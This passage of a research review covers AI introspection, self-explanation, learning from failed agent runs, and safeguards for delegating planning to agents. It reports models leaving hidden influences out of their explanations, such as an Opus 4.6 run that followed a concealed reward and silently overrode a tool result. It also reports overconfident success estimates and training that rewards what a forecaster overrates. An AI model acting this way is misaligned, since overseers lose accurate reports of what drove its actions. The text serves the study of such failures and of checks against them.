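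Some of the gap may come from chance agreement rather than missing explanations. Each preference had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model was uncommitted without the information, but a model that then takes a side can still agree with the user by chance, in which case there is no decision to record. If information from tools influenced the answers less, more of the matches would be due to chance, and the rate would fall even if the reasoning were complete.

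Hint experiments show whether a model's stated reasoning is complete, but they cannot show that the model has access to the internal causes of its answer. The hint is in the text, so a model that mentions it may have just reread the question.

### Naming a concept inserted into the activations

Lindsey inserted the cause directly into the network so that it would not appear in the text. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about, while adding the pattern to its activations. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

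Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When nothing was injected, the released Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

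Two later studies repeated the experiment with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500. The table gives the best layer for each rate in the Qwen and Llama models.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
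| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The measured false-alarm rates of zero are uncertain, because a true rate of nearly 10% could still produce no false alarms in 30 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. If it could partly read the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right one. On this account, the correct names come from the injection, which makes the model more likely to write the word. Some of the detections are doubtful too. In 29% of injection trials at one setting, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely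 to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the layers where it rarely made that mistake, it reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these false claims.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the separation between detecting an injection and naming what was injected, finding that the two rely on largely different parts of Gemma's network. The paper traces detection to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off the model's default answer of "no". Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Later training therefore gave Gemma the ability to tell the difference, but also taught it to deny having thoughts, which hides much of that ability.

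*Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can sometimes also report which concept was injected. The researchers removed the injection before asking about it, so it was no longer pushing the model to write the word, and the transcript was the same with and without an injection. Under some prompts, the responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers concede that an anomaly signal combined with lingering traces of the concept could produce this result.

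Naming an inserted concept is also much less than explaining a decision, but another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey inserted the activations for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, although Lindsey had planted that intention.

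### Describing preferences learned from examples

Researchers can also use training to give a model's choices a known cause. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with one type of choice to make. One character, "Macbeth", chose between flats according to floor area, ceiling height and three other attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. The models then had to state how much each attribute mattered, in separate sessions where they could not see their own choices.

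| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row works like a false-alarm check, showing that general knowledge of what people want in a flat cannot explain the later accuracy. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Practice in reporting also improved the models' accounts of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

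Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may not be introspecting, because the training that instilled a preference may also have instilled a separate tendency to describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes this more plausible by showing that adding a single pattern to the activations can make a model describe a trained behaviour. A single pattern seems less likely to explain reports of 500 separate weights. A better test would be to alter a preference inside the trained network and check whether the report also changes.

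### Testing self-knowledge without asking for it

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models with two games instead of using self-reports, which models can imitate from their training text. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, and tries to maximize the team's correct answers. A model with access to its own uncertainty should answer the questions it is sure about and pass those it is unsure about to the teammate.

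Ackerman had already measured how uncertain each model was about the same questions. Once adjusted for how hard the questions looked, the correlation between uncertainty and delegation was at most about 0.5, and often lower. The main alternative explanation is that models judge a question's difficulty from its wording, as an outsider could. Ackerman found that they relied heavily on such cues, and the adjustment may not remove all of the cues' influence.

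In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the first. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have answered. For comparison, Ackerman sometimes told the models only that their response had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but they could have done so by choosing at random or picking something implausible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed an effect on both sets of questions that such strategies could not explain, and it was modest.

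### Translating activations into text

When a model cannot or does not report why it acted, researchers can try to infer the cause from its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns the activations at one point in a text into a short description. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

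In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that answer. A separate method for tracing causes supported this.

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in descriptions of its activations. To test whether it had affected the answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much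 more often, so the description had captured something that influenced its choice.

However, many details in the descriptions are false. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several points in the text. A description can be false even when the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that started a natural language autoencoder from implausible descriptions. It captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, but a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary version's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a text can identify an activation without explaining the behaviour.

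Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, seem better at revealing what a model represents than why it acted. Bazzani and Mossing tested them on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Qwen was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. When a broken tool led Qwen to invent a result, the descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". But the researchers' improvements to the method did not help it determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

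*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for everyday behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict which edits of this kind would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including the autoencoder, gave it no advantage over the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

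Training the models themselves worked better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and trained them to predict whether a given edit would change what they did. The models improved substantially, even on planted hints, which were not part of the training. They may have learned which kinds of edit usually matter rather than how to inspect themselves. Anyone who can rerun the model can test an edit directly instead of relying on the model's prediction.

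## Learning from failed attempts

An agent's account of a failure can be useful even if it doesn't capture what happened inside the network. To avoid repeating the failure, the agent mainly needs to identify which of its choices to change. This is hard in a long task because the result comes at the end and the mistake may have happened much earlier. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

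### Finding the choice that caused the failure

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision may cause a run of dozens or hundreds of steps to fail. *DeFA* (2026) identifies that decision with the counterfactual question of whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that step and carried on from there. In one example, a web agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent makes the decisive error, a mistake in comparing two of the rankings. The failure shows only at step 19, where that mistake makes the final count wrong.

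DeFA has a language model answer the counterfactual question by reading the record. When researchers can restore an earlier state, they can test the answer instead. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method that estimates the value of an intermediate point by running several continuations from it. If 6 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step and only 1 of 10 from just after it, that step probably caused the failure. This method takes many extra runs, and it won't work if the step deleted the only copy of something.

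Reading the record of a failed attempt takes fewer resources but is an unreliable way to find the error. According to *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, identified the exact failing step in 38.8% of algorithm-generated records and 18.9% of hand-crafted ones. FALAT's own method, which traces how steps depend on one another, raised these rates to 46.0% and 29.1%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since experts often find it unclear which step was decisive.

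### Learning from reward alone

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy without anyone identifying the mistake. In GRPO, a widely used method for language models, the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a reward $R$. Training then computes an *advantage* for each attempt $j$:

$$\hat{A}^{j} = \frac{R^{j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that the same advantage applies to every token the model wrote in an attempt. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt and discourages the sensible steps in a failed one. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because good choices turn up more often in successes. If all eight attempts fail, every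 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and write down a lesson for it to read next time. A lesson can come from a single failure, and people can inspect it, but it can be wrong and only helps while it is in the model's prompt. Huang and colleagues, who built BenchTrace, note that methods that change the weights typically need thousands of training episodes, while memory methods like this one tend to stop improving within tens of episodes.

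### How Reflexion works

The best-known memory method is Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tested on household tasks, questions and programming.

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the outcome. In ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, a simple rule flagged runs in which the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.
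3. A language model reads the record and the verdict, then writes a diagnosis and a new plan.
4. The system stores this text in a memory that holds the last one to three diagnoses.
5. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with the stored text in its prompt.

With GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of learning, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without reflection. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%. On another Python set, its score fell from 80% to 77% because faulty programs often passed the tests it wrote for itself. On WebShop, the imitation shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

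### What a wrong lesson costs

One of their transcripts shows how a lesson can help. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, but after picking up the mug it went looking for a lamp elsewhere. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it decided that it had found one and twice tried to switch it on. It later concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

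The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location. The order of actions was probably not the problem, since the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. If the agent had instead written "the lamp on desk 2 is broken, so find another one", it might have spent the next attempt searching drawers and shelves.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much getting this right matters. It assumes that a lesson stays in memory unchanged and that attempts are otherwise independent.

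| Lesson in memory | Success on one more attempt | Success within five more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% |
| Correct | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Wrong | 10% | 41% |

With one attempt left, writing a lesson helps if more than 37.5% of lessons are correct. With five attempts left, more than 87% must be correct, because an agent without a lesson will probably find the lamp anyway, while a wrong lesson makes every attempt fail. So written lessons are most useful when few retries remain, and an agent with many retries should be more willing to drop a lesson that isn't working.

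### Lessons about the wrong object

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for wrong lessons in old logs of Reflexion agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents had written at least one diagnosis in 50 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 16 of these, at least half of the later diagnoses were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 diagnoses for those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task at the start of every attempt.

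Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*. The agent stores a false belief about the task, acts on it, and relies on it when writing the next diagnosis. To test whether the memory caused the failures, they reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts with memory now took one attempt each. The agent could not solve the other 14 within 10 attempts, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability.

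That explanation fits poorly with the old logs. The paper reports that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve with memory, but also counts none of them as solved. If the agent did solve most of them, wiping the memory made its results worse overall. It would also be odd for an agent looking for a tomato to end up cooling a mug. The analysis may have matched some logs to the wrong tasks, which would also produce diagnoses that never name the right object. This possibility makes the figure of 0 in 121 less reliable.

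The newer runs in the study do not have this problem. When a program picked out the failed actions and put them in the prompt along with the task, 86% of diagnoses had the right object, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time without this help but solved only 2, so a diagnosis can get the task right without including how to do it.

The HumanEval logs show a milder version of the fault. On four problems, the agent repeated nearly the same diagnosis across nine attempts. On one of them, it kept noting that its search did not update two bounds, but never identified the input on which the program failed. When the failing test and the type of error were added to the prompt, the agent solved one more problem but no longer solved another, so the number solved stayed at two of four. In the riddle-writing experiment described earlier, Weatherhead and colleagues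 also found that models usually repeated the same kind of fault after reflecting on it.

### Finding a failure and avoiding it later

BenchTrace tests how well an agent diagnoses a failure separately from how it uses the diagnosis. Half of the benchmark is the diagnosis test from the first section, in which Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 usually noticed a failure but seldom got the whole diagnosis right. In the other half, the agent learns from a record that contains one kind of failure, followed by up to nine records without it. Huang and colleagues then place the agent in a new run, at the point just before a similar failure occurred, and check whether the agent avoids it. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B avoided the failure.

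| Task | No memory | Reflexion | Best of six memory methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventures | 30% | 32% | 43% |
| Household chores | 15% | 16% | 29% |
| Grid navigation | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| School science | 51% | 58% | 65% |
| Web shopping | 58% | 54% | 61% |
| Group travel planning | 34% | 36% | 40% |

Reflexion was hardly better than no memory on most tasks. The last column overstates the benefit of memory because it shows the best of six results each time, and those results come from four different methods. The automatic check for avoidance was correct only about 82% of the time.

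Lessons became less effective as other records accumulated, and avoidance of known failures in the text adventures was substantially lower after nine unrelated records than with none. When the only lesson came from a different text adventure, every memory method scored below the agent without memory, apparently because agents applied the lesson too rigidly. A method can also perform relatively well while rarely avoiding known failures. In grid navigation, the ReMem method had the lowest avoidance rate, 15%, but won 34% of games, compared with 5% for the agent without memory.

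### Training an agent to reflect

The agents so far reflect because a prompt tells them to. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, combined reflection with reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate $\phi$ earns it a bonus:

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

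Here $\Phi$ is the agent's best average success rate on that task so far. If the agent finds the right product but fails to buy it, it might estimate 0.6. With $\Phi$ at 0.25, the failed attempt still gets a reward of 0.35, so training has something to reinforce. The lessons go into a memory, and the agent sees relevant ones in half of its later training attempts. It works without them in the other half so that it keeps exploring on its own.

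In one version, a prompt produces the reflections. In the other, training also rewards the agent for correctly predicting whether it succeeded. Neither version directly rewards lessons for being true. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that assigns credit more finely by comparing actions taken from the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Minesweeper |
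|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 42.7% | 28.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

Zhang and colleagues then added the parts to GRPO one at a time on WebShop.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
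| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted rewards | 74.7% |
| The same, with a bonus based on actual success | 75.0% |
| The same, with a bonus based on estimated progress | 79.7% |
| Discounted rewards and lessons from the most similar tasks | 70.1% |
| Discounted rewards and lessons chosen by RetroAgent's method | 78.6% |

About half of the trained version's 15-point gain over GRPO therefore comes from discounting, which changes how rewards add up over an attempt and involves no reflection. Estimated progress adds about 5 points. Lessons add 4 points if the system considers how well each one has worked, as well as task similarity, and tries neglected ones. They appear to do harm if it retrieves them by task similarity alone. Results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

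Removing the memory after training lowered the trained version's success rate only from 82.3% to 77.1%, so most of what it had learned was already in its weights.

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, train a model directly on its own written diagnoses. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, attempts a software problem and then explains what happened. Training makes that explanation more probable, without rewarding any action. On 500 held-out problems, the agent's success rate rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The gap of six problems is too small to rank the methods, but the explanation method reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

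Training on explanations also seems to have helped the model distinguish correct turns from incorrect ones. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the turns in old attempts as correct or incorrect. Training on explanations raised the probability of 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of 44% and 45%, respectively, as expected, since it rewards every token in an attempt equally.

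Light and colleagues also report that their method can start from only failed attempts. On two problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, training raised the success rate to 1.75% and 3.29%. But a model with a 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally before training.

Other methods reward a reflection for what happens after it. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) warns that passing the reward for a successful retry back to the failed attempt can reinforce the mistakes that caused the failure. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let their agent return to an earlier state of the game. They reward its reflection by the progress made afterwards minus the progress of the abandoned branch. This is better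 than rewarding final success, which may come despite a useless reflection. It still gives reflection too much credit, because agents abandon branches that have gone badly, and the next one will often go better by chance.

### Diagnosis, outcome or another try

When an agent fails a task, writes a diagnosis, and then succeeds, the diagnosis may not be the reason. Having another try, or knowing that the last one failed, may have been enough. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing groups of retries that start from the same failures. In the first group, the agent only tries again. In the second, it is also told that it failed, and in the third, it also writes a diagnosis.

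| What the agent gets | What the added ingredient tests |
|---|---|
| A fresh attempt and nothing else | Another try |
| Also the news that it failed | The outcome signal |
| Also the record of the failure and any feedback | The evidence |
| Also a written diagnosis | The diagnosis |

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared contrasting methods of learning from failed attempts. Each method took over after the same failed first attempt and had five more tries. The tasks were small exercises in operating web pages (MiniWoB) and shopping (WebShop). One method, ACE, keeps a growing list of advice. Another, VEX², which Bai and colleagues designed, has a language model list rival strategies and divide the remaining tries among them.

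| Model and tasks | Fresh attempts only | Reflexion | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45% | 51% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39% | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50% | 46% | 45% | 58% |

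In the top row, DeepSeek solved 75.5% of the tasks on its first attempt. Fresh attempts added almost 12 points, and Reflexion's diagnoses added less than 2 more. Comparing only the first and last attempts would therefore have overstated the effect of reflection, because most of the gain came from trying again. On WebShop, however, GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points more with diagnoses than with fresh attempts, a difference too large to be chance. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the computation, and writing lessons takes extra model calls.

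They also varied how often an agent built on GPT-4o-mini saw its stored diagnoses. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the agent with diagnoses led by 1 or 2 points on the second to fourth attempts, but by the fifth the agent without them led 50% to 49%. In ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its diagnoses reached 76% after three attempts and then stopped improving, while one that saw them three quarters of the time reached 81%. These gaps are small, but they fit the lamp example, in which a wrong lesson does more harm as retries accumulate. Shinn and colleagues had reported that HotPotQA agents without reflection never solved a question they had failed at first. In this experiment, the agent without diagnoses failed 64 questions at first and solved 14 of them on later attempts.

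Diagnosis helps more when the feedback is specific. In *DecompGym* (2026), models write programs for optimisation problems, and a judge explains why it rejected a program. After 119 failed first attempts, a fresh retry solved 67 problems and a retry with reflection solved 94. The reflecting models also received their previous program and advice based on the judge's explanation, so the extra 27 cannot be credited to the diagnosis alone. The benefit also varied by model. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with reflection and 61 without, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with it and 76 without. *RMSWeb* (2026) also found an advantage for reflection on web tasks that agents had failed at first. By the fifth round, 33.6% of the tasks had two successful runs with reflection and 20.9% without, though a teacher guided the retries in both groups.

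The effect of knowing whether an attempt succeeded is harder to measure. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, found that models improved on multiple-choice questions when told only that their answer was wrong, but the study had no comparison group that retried without being told. Fuller reflections helped more, although the models wrote them after seeing the correct answer. Shinn and colleagues tested the effect more directly with 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt, 60% with test results but no diagnosis, 52% with diagnosis but no test results, and 68% with both. Each gap of 8 points is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense because, without test results, the model could not tell when its program was already right and went on to damage working code.

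Even the fresh attempts in these comparisons rely on an outcome signal, because the experimenters stop each run at its first success. They also reset the environment after every failure. An agent that has deleted a company's billing folder gets no reset, so the relevant test is whether it does better the first time it encounters a similar folder. BenchTrace comes closer to measuring that.

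## Using these systems in planning roles

A company that gives an agent real work usually can't reset the environment after each failure, as researchers can. It has to decide beforehand how much to leave to the agent and how to limit the damage if the agent is wrong.

### Four roles for the disk-space agent

The agent from the first section, which has to free space on a server, could *propose* plans, such as deleting the old folder, archiving it or compressing the logs, and leave the choice to an administrator. This takes broad knowledge but little accuracy, because one good plan among several bad ones is enough if the administrator can recognise it.

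The system could also rank the plans by their forecast losses, which requires predicting what each action would do. Discrimination matters more than calibration for this task, because the ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts.

In a third role, the agent carries out an approved plan with checks. It might move the folder, then wait while a monitoring program confirms that every service still runs. It has to notice setbacks, stop when a check fails and report accurately what it did.

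Finally, the system could *act alone*, which requires all of these abilities and calibration, because it must itself compare the 5% chance of an outage with the 2% threshold above which archiving is the better choice.

The same weakness does different amounts of harm in each role.

| Role | If actions are irreversible | If the task is long | If the situation is new | If there is no outside feedback |
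|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A bad plan does harm only if the reviewer approves it | Reviewers miss flaws in long plans | The best option may be missing | The reviewer can judge only by reading |
| Rank | The first choice has to be right | Forecast errors add up | Unfamiliar options are easy to overrate | Nobody corrects the forecasts |
| Carry out with checks | The check has to come before the action | Each stage needs its own check | The checks may not cover the case | The agent has to detect setbacks itself |
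| Act alone | One mistake can outweigh many successes | Missed setbacks build up | Overconfidence goes unnoticed | People learn of a failure from the damage |

### What overconfidence does to delegation

On the coding tasks described earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex reported a 73% chance of success but succeeded 35% of the time. If a user gains 1 unit from each success and loses 1 from each failure, the agent's estimate implies an average gain of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 units per task. A user who hands over tasks whenever the expected result is positive would therefore hand these over, and would lose an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 units on each.

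With a gain of $G$, a loss of $L$ and a success rate of $p$, delegating pays when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a success gains 1 unit, and an agent that succeeds 35% of the time estimates its success rate at 73%. Delegating to it is worthwhile if a failure loses less than 0.54 units, but the agent's estimate makes it seem worthwhile up to 2.7 units. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the loss is between those two values. This range widens quickly as the agent's confidence rises. An agent that reports 99% seems worth using until a failure loses 99 units.

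The disk-space agent is vulnerable to this problem because an outage is much worse than a full disk. If the true chance that a program needs the folder is 5% but the agent estimates 1%, it calculates an expected loss of 1 for deletion and deletes the folder. The true expected loss from deletion is 5, compared with 2 for archiving.

Recalibration would stop the coding user's losses. If the corrected estimate is 35% for every task, the user delegates nothing and ends at zero. To gain the 35 units that the successful tasks are worth, the user would need discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks will succeed.

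### Backups, trial runs and staged execution

A user can also change the other terms of the calculation. If a check catches a share $c$ of failures before they do harm, and the safeguards cost $K$, the expected result is

$$pG - (1-p)(1-c)L - K$$

A backup reduces $L$ instead. The table uses the 35% success rate and invented figures for the safeguards, and leaves out $K$.

| Arrangement | Expected result per task |
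|---|---|
| No safeguard | −0.30 |
| Backup that undoes 80% of the damage | +0.22 |
| Trial run that catches 80% of failures | +0.22 |
| Both, if they work independently | +0.32 |
| One server first, then nine more | +0.29 |

The last row is an example of *staged execution*. It assumes that the same change would either work on all ten servers or fail on all ten, so stopping after a failure on the first limits the damage to that server. Staging doesn't help if the fault appears only after the other nine have been changed, or if the first server is unlike the rest.

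A trial run helps only if its result guides the decision. Qian and colleagues gave agents an exact simulator, but the agents sometimes misread or ignored its results. It therefore seems safer for the surrounding software to run the trial and block the action if the trial fails, without relying on the agent to interpret the result.

For the disk-space agent, the simplest safeguard is a grace period in which anyone can undo a deletion. If restoring the folder limits the loss from an outage to 10 units, deletion has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which makes it better than archiving. However, the folder still takes up space until the period ends, which is a problem when the disk is full. A 48-hour period also protects only programs that run often enough, such as a billing program that runs every midnight but not one that runs once a month.

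### External plan checkers

A separate program can check a plan before it is carried out. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor verify plans by themselves. They proposed a loop that uses the model mainly to generate ideas.

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A set of *critics* examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether every action is possible and the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and these can be language models.
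3. A controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again.
4. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

Any plan the system outputs satisfies the hard critics' rules, however poor the model is, but the model's skill determines how often the system outputs one. In early tests, up to 15 rounds of criticism raised success to 82% in Blocksworld but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the models rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

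In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding a checker to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The last two columns score their results, with a gain of 1 for acting on a correct plan and a loss of 1 for acting on a bad one. With a checker, an unsolved problem counts as 0 because the system can decline to act.

| Task | Solved, one attempt | Solved with checker | Expected result, one attempt | Expected result with checker |
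|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | −0.53 | +0.98 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | +0.28 | +0.94 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | −0.80 | +0.65 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | −0.75 | +0.44 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 16% | −0.92 | +0.16 |

Even in trip planning, where the system still failed on most problems, the expected result became positive. The loop multiplied the total cost by 2 to 6, but the cost per solved problem changed much less, and in Blocksworld it fell from $2.00 to $1.29. Some of the improvement must come from having several attempts, and Valmeekam and colleagues did not measure how much more the criticism contributed.

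Recent results have weakened the claim that language models can't plan. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argued that better prompting could match external verifiers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 245 of 360 hard problems without a checker. A checker would still help, because Gemini failed on the other 115. If a good plan scores +1, a bad plan −1 and a rejected plan 0, a user who acted on every plan would average +0.36, compared with +0.68 if a checker rejected the bad ones.

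A checker can catch only the errors its rules cover. If it tests whether a folder exists, but not which programs read it, it would approve the disastrous deletion. And if people can write down all the rules, they may not need a language model. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 standard Blocksworld problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and took 40 seconds each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this point and intend their design for problems too loosely specified for such planners.

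### Forecasts that choose experiments

Research agents can propose changes to a model's training much faster than they can test them, because each test may take hours on expensive processors. Ranking the changes by their predicted results is therefore attractive. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this approach in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), using 2,653 recorded experiments and mostly Claude Opus 5 as the forecaster.

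Across five settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. Increasing the model's reasoning effort helped much less. In one setting, raising it from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the earlier results at low effort improved it to 0.89.

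Wang and colleagues then had the model pick 3 of 16 candidate experiments in that setting, and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best in the pool. Compared with picking at random, using the model's forecasts cut this shortfall by 79% without records and by 95% with them. In simulated research over eight rounds, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records than without. Like the forecasts of social-science trials, these forecasts are good enough for deciding what to test, but the tests still have to be run.

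In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes, using GPT-6 Sol's forecasts as the reward. Without those tests, the forecaster had only its original 100 results, and its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37% during training, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell because training reinforces whatever the forecaster overrates, which is also a problem in automatic search. For example, one change to a training algorithm had a positive forecast but made the target model worse, and its share of the proposals for that model rose from 30% to 79%.

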